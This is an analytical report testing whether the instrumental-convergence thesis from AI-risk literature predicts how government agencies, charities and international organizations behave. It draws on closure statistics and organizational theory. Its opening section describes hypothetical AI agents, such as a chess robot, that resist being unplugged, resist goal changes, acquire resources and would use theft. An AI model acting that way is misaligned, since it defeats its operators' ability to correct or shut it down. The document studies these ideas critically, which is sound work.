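# How well instrumental convergence predicts the behavior of human institutions

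## The convergence argument and what it predicts about institutions

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. The claim developed in writing about artificial intelligence, where it supports the worry that a machine with a harmless purpose might still resist its operators or compete with them for resources. But little of the reasoning is specific to machines. Government agencies, firms, charities, international bodies and states also pursue stated purposes, and auditors, journalists and historians have long observed them doing so. If the claim is a good guide to how goal-directed agents behave, it should fit these institutions too.

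### The argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one of the first full statements of the convergence argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

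Omohundro's later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If someone added checkers to its goal, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. Computing power improves its play, and money buys chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so it has no reason to limit itself to honest methods. The robot's self-protection and pursuit of resources follow from its chess goal and some planning ability, without anyone having given it a fear of death or a love of money.

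The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (keeping one's present final goals from changing, or goal preservation for short), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition.

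The qualifications in that paper get less attention than the list, but they matter a good deal for institutions. Survival is useful to an agent whose goal extends into the future, but Bostrom says only that such an agent would care about it "to some degree". An agent may also have good reason to change its own final goals: to win the trust of partners who can see what it wants, because others have preferences about its goals, because one of its goals concerns what its goals should be, or because a rarely used part of them takes more resources to keep than it is worth. Omohundro adds cases of duress: a system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than lose them all. A charity with one large donor can face similar pressure to change its goals.

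The prediction that agents will seek resources is also conditional. Bostrom allows that acquiring more may not be worthwhile when it requires large sacrifices or when competitors already hold the available resources. But even an agent with a modest goal may not stop at modest resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it really has 32, provided it gave up nothing that matters to get them. Institutions almost never meet that condition, because grants come with reporting duties, new staff need managers, and new powers attract new enemies.

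### From having a reason to acting on it

Bostrom argues from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third that the argument for AI catastrophe needs. Goal Realization, the weakest of the three, holds that several things would increase an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that they are likely to pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity.

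Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own aims, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a cancer charity could use more money for nearly everything it does and still refuse a tobacco company's donation. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Pursuit either, because Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how much an agent will pursue or at whose expense. Thorstad wants his monthly salary, but like nearly everyone else who pursues money, he doesn't want to rule the world.

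Of the three claims, Goal Pursuit is the one that the institutional record can properly test. Goal Realization hardly needs testing for institutions, since an inspectorate, for example, can't inspect anything without a budget. The evidence mostly can't test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, although it matters how far institutions go and what they do to others on the way.

### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to derive behavior from reasons mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves among a finite set of states, each with some reward. The agent is optimal, meaning it always acts to collect the most reward it can. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself.

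Suppose an agency can either close or continue as a regulator, a research institute or a grant-maker. It cares only about which of these four outcomes it reaches, and it values them at 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Closure has the top value in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and in the other 18 the best plan is to avoid closing. If all 24 orders are equally likely, the probability that avoiding closure is optimal is three in four. With a hundred possible outcomes, only one of which is closure, it would be 99 in 100.

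Turner and colleagues prove a general version by the same kind of shuffling. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of reassigning them among the states. If one choice leads to a copy of everything a rival choice leads to, plus something more, then under certain conditions on the environment more of the reassignments favor the first choice. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average if its goal were drawn from some distribution of possible goals. If each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agency with all four outcomes open can expect to reach 0.8, while one already locked into closure can expect 0.5. They conclude that agents maximizing average reward would tend to avoid shutdown, but they only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

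The convergence argument turns a count of goals into a forecast by assuming that the goals are equally likely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends random goals as a way to represent ignorance, because if we know nothing about what an agent wants, we have no reason to expect it to favor one outcome over another. That is reasonable for an unknown machine but odd for an institution, whose founders generally wrote down its purpose. Suppose that legislators set up commissions to deliver one report and disband, and that seven times in ten they succeed in making this the commission's settled aim. Closure is then the favorite outcome in at least seven cases out of ten and avoiding it is optimal in at most three, so the forecast reverses even though the four possible outcomes are the same as before.

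Turner and colleagues note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good goals. In a companion post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner concedes that rewards in realistic tasks are not distributed evenly and independently over outcomes. Later versions of the theorem drop the assumption that they are, but "most" still means most reassignments, each counted once.

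Thorstad takes the point further with the example of a man who meets an old lady at a street corner and could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Adding crimes to the list increases the number of reassigned value systems that favor crime, but makes him hardly more likely to commit one. The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, and the theorem then favors going there. The same problem arises for the agency, because closing might mean merging with a sister body, handing its tasks to a ministry, or winding up and returning the money. Counting these three separately, alongside the three ways of staying open, lowers the probability of staying open from three in four to one in two, though nothing about the agency has changed.

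The counting argument gives only a shaky default, and only to someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many decision-makers that fall short of optimal, as long as changing their goals would redirect their choices in the right way. This matters for institutions, which are not perfect agents. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but few institutions have ever had such a chance.

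### Three predictions

Carried over to institutions, the argument yields three predictions. (To say that an institution seeks something is, for now, shorthand for what its leaders and staff do in its name.)

The convergence argument predicts that institutions will act to avoid closure. An advisory board that lasts eighty years because people have forgotten it exists is not an example of this, since it did nothing to preserve itself.

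The convergence argument implies that institutions will seek more money, staff, territory or authority than their current work requires, because the surplus would expand what they could do later. This is a stronger claim than that they will ask for what their present work requires, which any competent organization does.

The convergence argument predicts that institutions will protect their missions from change, including change imposed by a principal. A principal is a person or body entitled to direct or close the institution, such as a legislature, an owner or a member state.

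Cognitive enhancement and better technology are poor tests of the convergence argument, so this report leaves them out. Nearly every organization trains its staff and buys new computers, usually with its principal's approval, and almost any theory would predict this.

Cases where the predictions conflict are more informative than cases where they agree. Bostrom holds that goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since survival matters to the agent only as a means. An institution that cared only about its mission would rather close than continue with a different one. An institution that changes its mission to stay open confirms the prediction that it will resist closure but contradicts the prediction that it will preserve its mission. It also looks less like the chess robot than like human beings, who Bostrom says often value their own survival for its own sake.

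### What would count against them

A fair test needs a real threat or a real opportunity. An agency that no one ever tried to abolish gives no evidence of how it would have responded to an attempt. The institution must also be able to respond, for example through allies in the legislature, money for lawyers or control of its own charter. Someone must have observed what it did, and there must be some evidence of why. Employees who fear for their pensions, a minister who wants to keep the agency and a director who thinks the work unfinished may all produce the same lobbying campaign, but only the director clearly has the motive in the convergence argument. Minutes and private letters are much better evidence of motive than press releases, because the spokesman for a threatened body will call its work vital whatever the motive.

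A more serious problem is that the thesis is qualified in ways that let it explain any outcome. Omohundro's drives operate unless something counteracts them. Bostrom's agents care about survival to some degree. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes that agents pursuing problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal". Each qualification is sensible on its own. But if an agency fights its abolition, the drive can explain it, and if the agency goes quietly, something must have counteracted the drive, so the thesis doesn't predict which will happen.

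The remedy is to define the terms before looking at the cases. An exception should count only if an observer could have identified it beforehand from the charter, the law or the accounts. A defender of the thesis can legitimately set aside institutions with bounded goals, which are goals that an institution can fully achieve and after which more resources add little. But the thesis then no longer covers those institutions, and if there are many of them, the "wide range" was not so wide. Resistance should count only if the institution gives something up in order to resist. A single letter of protest would satisfy "to some degree" but would be almost no evidence for the thesis.

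A test of the argument also has to specify how many institutions must behave as predicted. Tarsney glosses a convergent goal as one that a rational agent with random final goals would be more likely than not to pursue. This suggests that more than half of the institutions that meet the conditions for a fair test should do what the argument predicts, which is a low and reasonable threshold. A single spectacular case can't show whether the threshold is met, and neither can a collection of famous survivors, because it leaves out the institutions that failed.

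| Prediction | Counts in favor | Counts against | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions act to avoid closure | Leaders spend money, effort or concessions to keep the institution open | An institution that could have continued closes itself, or accepts a closure it had the means to fight | Nobody threatened it, or it had no way to respond |
| They seek resources beyond current need | It pursues money, staff, territory or authority that its present work does not require | It refuses or caps resources it could have had | Its budget grows because a legislature gave it more work |
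| They protect their mission | It resists a change of purpose at some cost to itself | It abandons a purpose it could have kept, or trades the whole of it for survival | It changes its methods, or gives up part of its purpose to save the rest |

When an institution doesn't behave as the convergence argument predicts, the reason determines which of Thorstad's claims the case counts against. Trustees who close a foundation by spending all its money, because the money will do more good now, have judged that survival would not serve the foundation's goal. If they are right, their case counts against Goal Realization. If officials could have saved a useful agency but kept quiet because they thought it improper to lobby the legislature that employs them, their case counts against Goal Pursuit but not Goal Realization.

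## Whether institutions have goals, and how they come to protect themselves

The convergence argument starts from an agent with a goal. The chess robot has a goal because the example gives it one. A mine safety inspectorate has a statute, a minister, a director, four hundred staff and a union, and it isn't obvious that together they form something that could have a reason to survive. So far, this report has used phrases like "what an institution seeks" as shorthand. Whether they can be literally true depends on whether a group can have goals of its own.

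### Groups as agents

List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the opinion of a group that has to reason can't just be the opinion of most of its members. They begin with a court where a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. Majorities then hold that there was a contract and that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

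The same thing can happen to a board deciding whether to close a charity. Suppose three trustees agree that the charity should stay open if and only if its work still needs doing and nobody else would do it as well as the charity does.

| | The work still needs doing | Nobody else would do it as well | The charity should stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee B | Yes | No | No |
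| Trustee C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but if the board votes on every question, it contradicts itself by accepting both reasons for staying open and voting to close. If it votes only on the reasons and then draws the conclusion, the charity stays open, although two of the three trustees think it should close. If it votes only on the conclusion, the charity closes. So whether this charity preserves itself depends on its voting procedure, even though the trustees' beliefs and values are the same in both cases. The conflict is sharper in another of List and Pettit's examples, in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three grounds for doing so, but all three workers vote against it.

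List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting to any procedure that can handle every combination of consistent individual views, gives each member the same weight, and decides every question in the same way, based only on the votes on that question. No such procedure can guarantee that the group takes a position on every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

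The table shows why for a board of three. "The work still needs doing", "nobody else would do it as well" and "the charity should not stay open" each have two votes. A procedure that treats trustees alike and questions alike must give all three statements the same answer. If the board accepts them all, it contradicts itself. Rejecting them all is also contradictory, because the board then holds that the charity should stay open even though the work doesn't need doing and somebody else would do it as well.

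Real groups manage this problem by giving something up. Some let a chair or a board of directors decide when the votes conflict. Others choose in advance which questions count as premises and derive the remaining answers from those, though members often disagree about which questions those are. Members may also talk until their views are close enough that the problem disappears. Or the group can require a larger majority, which leaves many questions undecided. With three linked questions, consistency is guaranteed only if each decision needs more than two thirds of the votes. The three trustees would therefore have to be unanimous, and on the votes above they would decide nothing.

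List and Pettit think groups with a purpose can't avoid this problem, because their past judgments bear on later ones. They imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defense spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. If it settles each question by majority vote, it may make promises it can't all keep. To pursue its purpose, it must sometimes hold to what its earlier judgments imply even when most members now disagree. Such a party has a position of its own, in the sense that you couldn't discover it by tallying its members' current opinions. This is the best reason for treating some groups as agents. In *Collective Wisdom*, List adds that a group needs an organizational structure for producing joint judgments, such as a voting procedure or a protocol for deliberation, which a random crowd of pedestrians lacks.

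A skeptic can use the theorem to argue that many institutions are poor candidates for an argument about rational agents, because they vote item by item and are therefore liable to be incoherent. This objection seems right for some institutions but not others. An inspectorate with one director and a short statute can keep a consistent position for years, while an assembly of governments that votes on each paragraph separately may be unable to. The convergence argument therefore applies to some institutions more than others, and the evidence for it should be better where someone is responsible for keeping the institution's decisions consistent.

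### Coalitions and garbage cans

Other theorists doubt that most organizations have settled, consistent goals. Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a shifting coalition of groups with different interests. Sales staff may want a stylish product, for example, while engineers want a reliable one. The firm attends to these goals one after another, so incompatible aims can coexist for a long time without anyone reconciling them. In good years, the firm also has more money than it needs to keep everybody cooperating. Cyert and March called this surplus "organizational slack", and it lets groups pursue projects that they would have to drop in a bad year. On this view, a growing budget need not serve any overall mission, and may only help members avoid conflict with each other.

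*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) draws on studies of universities to describe "organized anarchies", where preferences are vague and inconsistent, members don't understand how the organization's processes work, and the people involved in decisions keep changing. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing move through the organization more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to coincide. For example, someone with a computer to install looks for a problem it could solve.

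They turned this into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. In each period, the decision makers put their effort into whichever available choice is closest to completion, and problems attach to choices by the same rule. A choice goes through once it has accumulated enough effort to deal with the problems attached to it. But if those problems move to another choice, less effort is needed, and the decision can go through without solving any of them. The simulation produces decisions without any variable for the organization's goal. A university run this way might put up a new building because a dean with a building plan happened to attend a meeting about enrollment. An observer who saw only the new building could mistake it for a strategy of expansion.

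The coalition view threatens the convergence argument less than it seems to. Sales staff and engineers disagree about what the firm should make, but neither group gets what it wants if the firm shuts down, so their different goals give both a reason to protect it. This is a kind of convergence, but the agents are the members, who use the firm as a means to their own goals.

The garbage can model is harder to reconcile with instrumental convergence, because it leaves organizations with few stable preferences that could converge. But Cohen and colleagues say it describes only part of what almost any organization does, part of the time, and is most conspicuous in public, educational and illegitimate organizations. It probably doesn't describe how an organization responds to a threat of closure, when everyone faces the same problem at once and few employees stop taking part in decisions about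 whether they will have a job. The model is more useful as a warning against reading a purpose into routine growth, where the evidence for one is often thin.

### Official and operative goals

Even an institution that reasons consistently may not be pursuing the goal in its charter. The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished official goals, which appear in charters and annual reports, from operative goals, which have to be inferred from the institution's actual policies. Kerr (1975) gives "All Americans are entitled to health care" as an example of an official goal. Almost nobody objects to it, because it leaves out where the money will come from and what else will have to be given up. An operative goal includes those details, so fewer people support it.

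Perrow's study of a general hospital shows how far an institution's operative goals can diverge from its official ones. As control of the hospital passed from its trustees to its doctors and later to its administrators, its official goals changed only gradually, while its operative goals changed sharply. The hospital turned from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, and put more weight on research relative to teaching.

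To test the three predictions against operative goals, an observer first has to work out the institution's goal from decisions in which survival and growth were not at stake, such as which mines the inspectors visit or which patients the hospital admits. The institution's behavior under threat is informative only after that. If the observer infers the goal from all of an agency's behavior, an agency that grows every year will appear to have growth as a final goal, and the case will be no evidence for instrumental convergence.

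### Three routes to self-protection

Suppose the mine inspectorate outlasts several governments that wanted to abolish it. At least three quite different histories could explain its survival.

In one, the director works out that if the inspectorate closes, nobody will inspect the mines and miners will die, so the director spends money and political favors to keep it open. As with the chess robot, survival is a means to the mission. The director would let the inspectorate close if, say, a better-equipped body offered to take over the inspections.

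In another inspectorate, the staff put up the same fight because the inspectors have mortgages and pensions and the deputy director enjoys the position. Robert Michels, who studied European parties and unions before the First World War, thought leaders' attachment to their own positions was a powerful force in such organizations. The staff do have instrumental reasons, since a salary is useful for most things a person might want. But the goals are theirs, and the inspectorate is only a means to them. If a minister offered everyone the same pay and rank elsewhere, they would lose their motive to fight, whether or not anyone went on inspecting mines.

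In the remaining history, nobody fights to protect the inspectorate. The legislature happened to create it by statute rather than executive order, and funded it with a levy on mine owners that finance ministers could not easily cut. Other inspectorates opened in the same decade with less legal and financial protection and have since closed. This one survived because its statute and levy made it hard to close.

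Only the director's reasoning is instrumental convergence in the strict sense, because only there does the reason to survive come from the institution's own final goal. That reasoning should carry over to any capable agent that must continue to exist to achieve its goal. The staff's motive carries over only to institutions that people depend on for a living. Selection, in which traits that favor survival become more common because institutions without them disappear, carries over only to populations where some members have been dying out.

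### Selection without a motive

The economist Armen Alchian made the classic case that a firm's survival doesn't depend on its motives in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists at the time explained what firms did by assuming that they maximize profits. Alchian replied that firms can't know which action will maximize profits when the future is uncertain, and that much of economics can do without the assumption. Firms that make positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intend. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if all of them are foolish.

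He imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. After a while, only the travelers on that road are still going. They picked it by luck, though an observer might admire their foresight. If the gasoline moves to a different road, the pattern of travel changes too, although no traveler has changed course.

Long survival isn't evidence of skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping once both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand, if the players left the game to their heirs. Alchian concludes that one can infer nothing from a business's survival for a hundred years without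 knowing how many businesses started out with it and what risks they took, and his reasoning also applies to agencies.

Hannan and Freeman brought selection into sociology in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*. They argued that strong pressures hold an organization's structure in place, so competition and selection among organizations deserve models of their own, whereas the dominant view was that organizations adapt to their surroundings. The resulting field, organizational ecology, studies how organizations open and close across a whole population, such as all the restaurants in a city. Its central idea is that any environment can support only so many organizations of one kind. Beyond that number, each newcomer makes the others more likely to fail.

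A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 durable institutions, each with a 2 percent chance of closing in any year, and 1,000 fragile ones, each with an 8 percent chance. If no new institutions open and none changes type, then after *t* years, on average, 1,000 × 0.98^*t* durable institutions and 1,000 × 0.92^*t* fragile ones will still be open.

| Years | Durable type still open | Fragile type still open | Durable share of survivors |
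|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 817 | 434 | 65% |
| 25 | 603 | 124 | 83% |
| 50 | 364 | 15 | 96% |

After fifty years, about 96 percent of the surviving institutions are the durable type, though none of them tried to survive and most durable institutions have closed. The effect is weaker when new institutions keep opening. If equal numbers of both types open every year, the durable share eventually levels off at 80 percent.

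The calculation also applies when the durable trait is a willingness to resist closure. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 new institutions have leaders who resist closure, and that resisting cuts the yearly risk of closing from 8 percent to 2 percent. After fifty years, about 36 of those 100 remain, along with about 14 of the other 900, so resisters make up 72 percent of the survivors. A researcher who studied only the survivors might declare the convergence prediction confirmed, even though nine in ten of the original institutions did not resist. A fair count therefore has to start from a list of all the institutions founded.

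Something similar may be true of resistance to change. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) derive a theorem that selection raises the median level of resistance to changes in basic structure over time in a population of organizations that admits no newcomers. The theorem is about structure, and an organization's mission can change while its structure stays the same. But it means that a population of old, rigid institutions is not by itself evidence that anyone in them was protecting a goal.

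### Telling the routes apart

Selection changes the mix of institutions without changing any one of them, so testing for it requires records of a whole cohort, including the institutions that closed. If the survivors differed from the others when they opened, in their legal basis or funding, that points to selection. If they started out much like the others and their leaders made sacrifices once a threat appeared, somebody was acting to preserve them. Both can occur together, as they do with institutions that fight to survive. Selection can explain why such institutions are common among old ones, while something else explains why each of them fights.

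To tell whether people are defending an institution's mission or its staff's interests, we need a case where the two diverge. For example, a mine inspection agency might face a merger that keeps the inspections but dismisses the inspectors, or a transfer that keeps the inspectors but ends the inspections. A director who accepts the merger and fights the transfer is probably reasoning from the mission, and a union that accepts the transfer and fights the merger probably is not. Most real proposals threaten both the mission and the staff, which makes the motives hard to distinguish. Even private letters may not reveal the motive, because people who have spent twenty years inspecting mines tend to believe sincerely that mines need inspecting.

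*Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) is the best test of selection among government bodies. It follows 142 independent US federal agencies from the 1930s to 2011 and estimates each agency's yearly risk of termination. Some of the strongest influences on that risk dated from an agency's founding. A sunset clause, which sets an end date or some other limit on an agency's life, roughly tripled the risk. Agencies created by an executive or departmental order were at higher risk than those created by an act of Congress. The risk was also higher for agencies founded when many others already existed.

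Crowding also mattered. Once there were more than 66 independent agencies, each new one raised the risk for the rest, and a 10 percent increase in their number raised it by 19 percent. Nearly all of the added risk fell on agencies whose founding president had left office. An agency's leaders control none of these factors, so selection could explain much of the difference in survival. But politicians also affect survival deliberately. Presidents protect the agencies they create, and legislators sometimes design an agency to outlast its opponents, in which case its durability reflects the legislators' goals rather than the agency's.

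Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also tracked changes in agencies' missions, as listed in the official government manual. Agencies that changed their missions in the two years before relevant legislation were more likely to close, and for those that did so in the same year, the risk was about fourteen times as high. Only agencies that changed their missions after the legislation were more likely to survive. If leaders were good at saving their agencies by adapting, the earlier changes should have helped too.

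This is evidence against crediting long-lived agencies with foresight, but weaker evidence about their motives. An agency already in trouble is more likely to rewrite its mission, so the danger may have caused the change. The manual also doesn't record informal lobbying, such as a private meeting with a committee chairman. The count of terminations includes mergers and splits, some of which an agency's leaders may have welcomed. Most importantly, the study measures whether agencies survived, while the convergence argument predicts what they will try to do, so an agency that fights closure and loses supports the argument as much as one that wins.

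## How often public bodies are closed, and whether they resist

Researchers have counted closures in several large populations of public bodies and found that many of the bodies didn't last, although political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never close. Even if closures were rare, that would be weak support for the prediction that institutions act to avoid closure, because closures would also be rare if nobody tried to close them. There is much less evidence on whether the bodies fought to stay open.

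### Counting closed agencies

The best-known evidence for the old view comes from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman checked which of about 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Twenty-seven of them, or about 15 percent, had closed, which is roughly one closure a year for every 300 agencies.

Later authors disagree about how many agencies those 27 closures should be measured against. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, give the 15 percent figure. But Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, writes that 27 of 421 agencies closed, or only 6 percent. The 421 seems to combine the agencies of 1923 with newer ones that Kaufman found in 1973. The newer ones were all still open in 1973, so they shouldn't be counted, and 15 percent is the better figure.

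Even 15 percent is probably too low for agencies in general. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 existed in neither of Kaufman's two years, so his sample misses many short-lived agencies. Lewis adds that Kaufman looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones. Many of the agencies in his sample also performed core functions of the state, which governments rarely give up. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

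Lewis avoided much of this bias by tracking each agency from its creation. He used the official government manual to list 426 federal agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. (He gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent.) The agencies were open for a combined 6,550 years, so the closure rate was just under 4 percent a year, more than ten times the rate in Kaufman's sample.

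Lewis counts an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. He doesn't count an agency that only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one. Functions often survive a closure. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. But the same Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines along with most of its functions, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs.

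Both would be closures by Lewis's definition, but a director who cared only about the mission had much less reason to fight for the commission than for the Bureau of Mines.

### Who closes agencies, and when

Lewis's main finding is that agencies are more likely to close when their political opponents gain power. An agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the one who was in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government. It was highest for agencies that were created under one party's full control and later faced full control by the other, which more than tripled the risk.

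The agencies of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, fit this pattern less well. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen followed 63 federal bodies from Roosevelt's first term and found only 16 still open in 2007. About half had lasted no more than twelve years. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress for 83 percent of the closures, so in most cases the party that had set up the agency also shut it down. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, abolished none of them. Some of the bodies that closed early had provided relief from poverty and unemployment, and the need for them faded as the economy recovered, so their closure may have met little resistance.

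The risk of closure also varies with an agency's age. The economist Anthony Downs argued that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, because it has had time to win the support of the groups it serves. This is close to the convergence argument, since the agency acquires allies partly as a means of survival. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested the idea on Lewis's data and found instead that the risk of closure starts low, peaks at around five years, and then falls.

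They explain the peak by how politicians learn about a new agency. Most of the information comes from rare events, such as a scandal or a disaster, so a new agency is hard to judge. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, so politicians wait until they have learned enough to be fairly sure they want to. An agency that survives this period is then relatively safe.

The same reasoning implies that budget deficits should protect agencies, because closing an agency costs money in the short run. The government has to pay severance, placate the agency's supporters, and find someone else to do any work the law still requires. Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures when deficits were high. They estimate that the risk of closure is roughly 50 percent higher when the budget balance is about $100 billion better.

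The timing of the peak is uncertain, since the risk in year two was not statistically distinguishable from the risk in year five, and the peak comes later in some of the models. Downs predicted the decline after the peak, but selection would also produce it. The politicians' incentives explain the early rise and the effect of deficits, regardless of how hard the agencies fight.

In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) studied what agencies do to help themselves. They used the same 142 independent US agencies that van Witteloostuijn and colleagues later used, 74 of which had closed by the end of 2011. Changing the mission made no significant difference to survival overall. But like van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, they found that agencies that made changes ahead of legislation had a higher risk of closure, about seven times the usual level when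 the change came a year before the legislation.

Boin, Kofman and colleagues suggest that a change nobody asked for attracts political attention and makes an agency look troubled. They conclude that waiting for a clear order may be an agency's best chance of survival. The evidence is fairly weak, because missions changed in the year before legislation in only about 1 percent of the 4,885 agency-years, or around fifty cases.

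If they are right, though, the prediction about closure becomes harder to test, because obeying the legislature would be a good way for an agency to survive. Leaders who wanted above all to keep their agency open would usually behave like leaders who simply thought they should do as they were told, and the two could be told apart only by how they responded to an order to close.

### International organizations

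Scholars of international relations also used to assume that the bodies they studied were very durable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, tested this on 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average. Closures were especially common around the two world wars and the Great Depression. Organizations with worldwide membership or broad purposes lasted longer than regional or narrow ones.

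She also recorded how each organization ended. Successors replaced 61, member states dissolved 58, and 48 lapsed through inactivity. Another 40 merged with other organizations or became part of them, and 4 reached the end of a fixed term. Excluding the organizations that had successors or merged leaves 117, which is 21 percent of the total. So in nearly half of the deaths, the work, and perhaps many of the staff, may have moved elsewhere.

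It can also be hard to tell whether an organization is dead. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni follows the usual convention of counting an organization as dead after ten years without activity, but the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body, is hard to classify this way. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) describes how it stopped holding meetings in 1994 and met in full again in 2012, after the Arab Spring. But *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre 2022) classifies it as dead from 2007, while noting that its secretariat still operates. The same paper reports that a standard dataset lists a commission for protecting the river Moselle as dead, although it still has a working secretariat in Trier.

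Gray deals with such cases by adding a third category, "zombies", between living and dead organizations. A living organization holds at least one internal meeting a year and makes some progress toward its stated goals. A dead one never meets and has no visible activity, even if it still exists on paper. Zombies keep their offices open and meet fairly regularly but accomplish little of what their members set them up to do. Gray classifies about 52 percent of international economic organizations since 1950 as alive, 38 percent as zombies and 10 percent as dead. These shares may not hold for other kinds of organization, such as military alliances, which she didn't study.

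Zombies have outlasted their usefulness, but they are weaker evidence for self-preservation than they seem, because an organization can continue without anyone acting to preserve it. Its member states may find it easier to pay small annual dues than to negotiate its end, and diplomats may be happy to attend one more summit. Gray's explanation also counts against the idea that determined staff keep zombies alive. She argues that organizations stay vigorous when they can attract talented officials and give them some independence, and that those that can't are more likely to become zombies or die. If zombies survived because their officials fought for them, we would expect those officials to be unusually capable.

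Debre and Dijkstra's *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2020) provides better evidence that having more staff helps an organization survive. Of the 150 international organizations in its sample, which covers 1815 to 2014, 36 died, 16 were replaced by successors and 9 were absorbed into other organizations. For organizations with more than 50 staff, the risk of death was about a ninth that of smaller ones in the main model for the years since 1945, and about a quarter in a model going back to 1815. Wars between members, falling incomes and treaty clauses that allowed flexibility had no significant effect on the risk of death.

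In one of Debre and Dijkstra's models, majority voting and the breadth of an organization's purpose reach significance, so their claim that secretariat size is the only significant variable explaining death is slightly too strong. The staff data have larger problems. Exact numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps are among those that failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organization's staff as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizable one, so an obscure organization that collapsed decades ago could end up in the small group partly because it had collapsed and nobody wrote much about it. They also added prominent bodies such as the United Nations and NATO to their random sample, all of them large organizations that survived.

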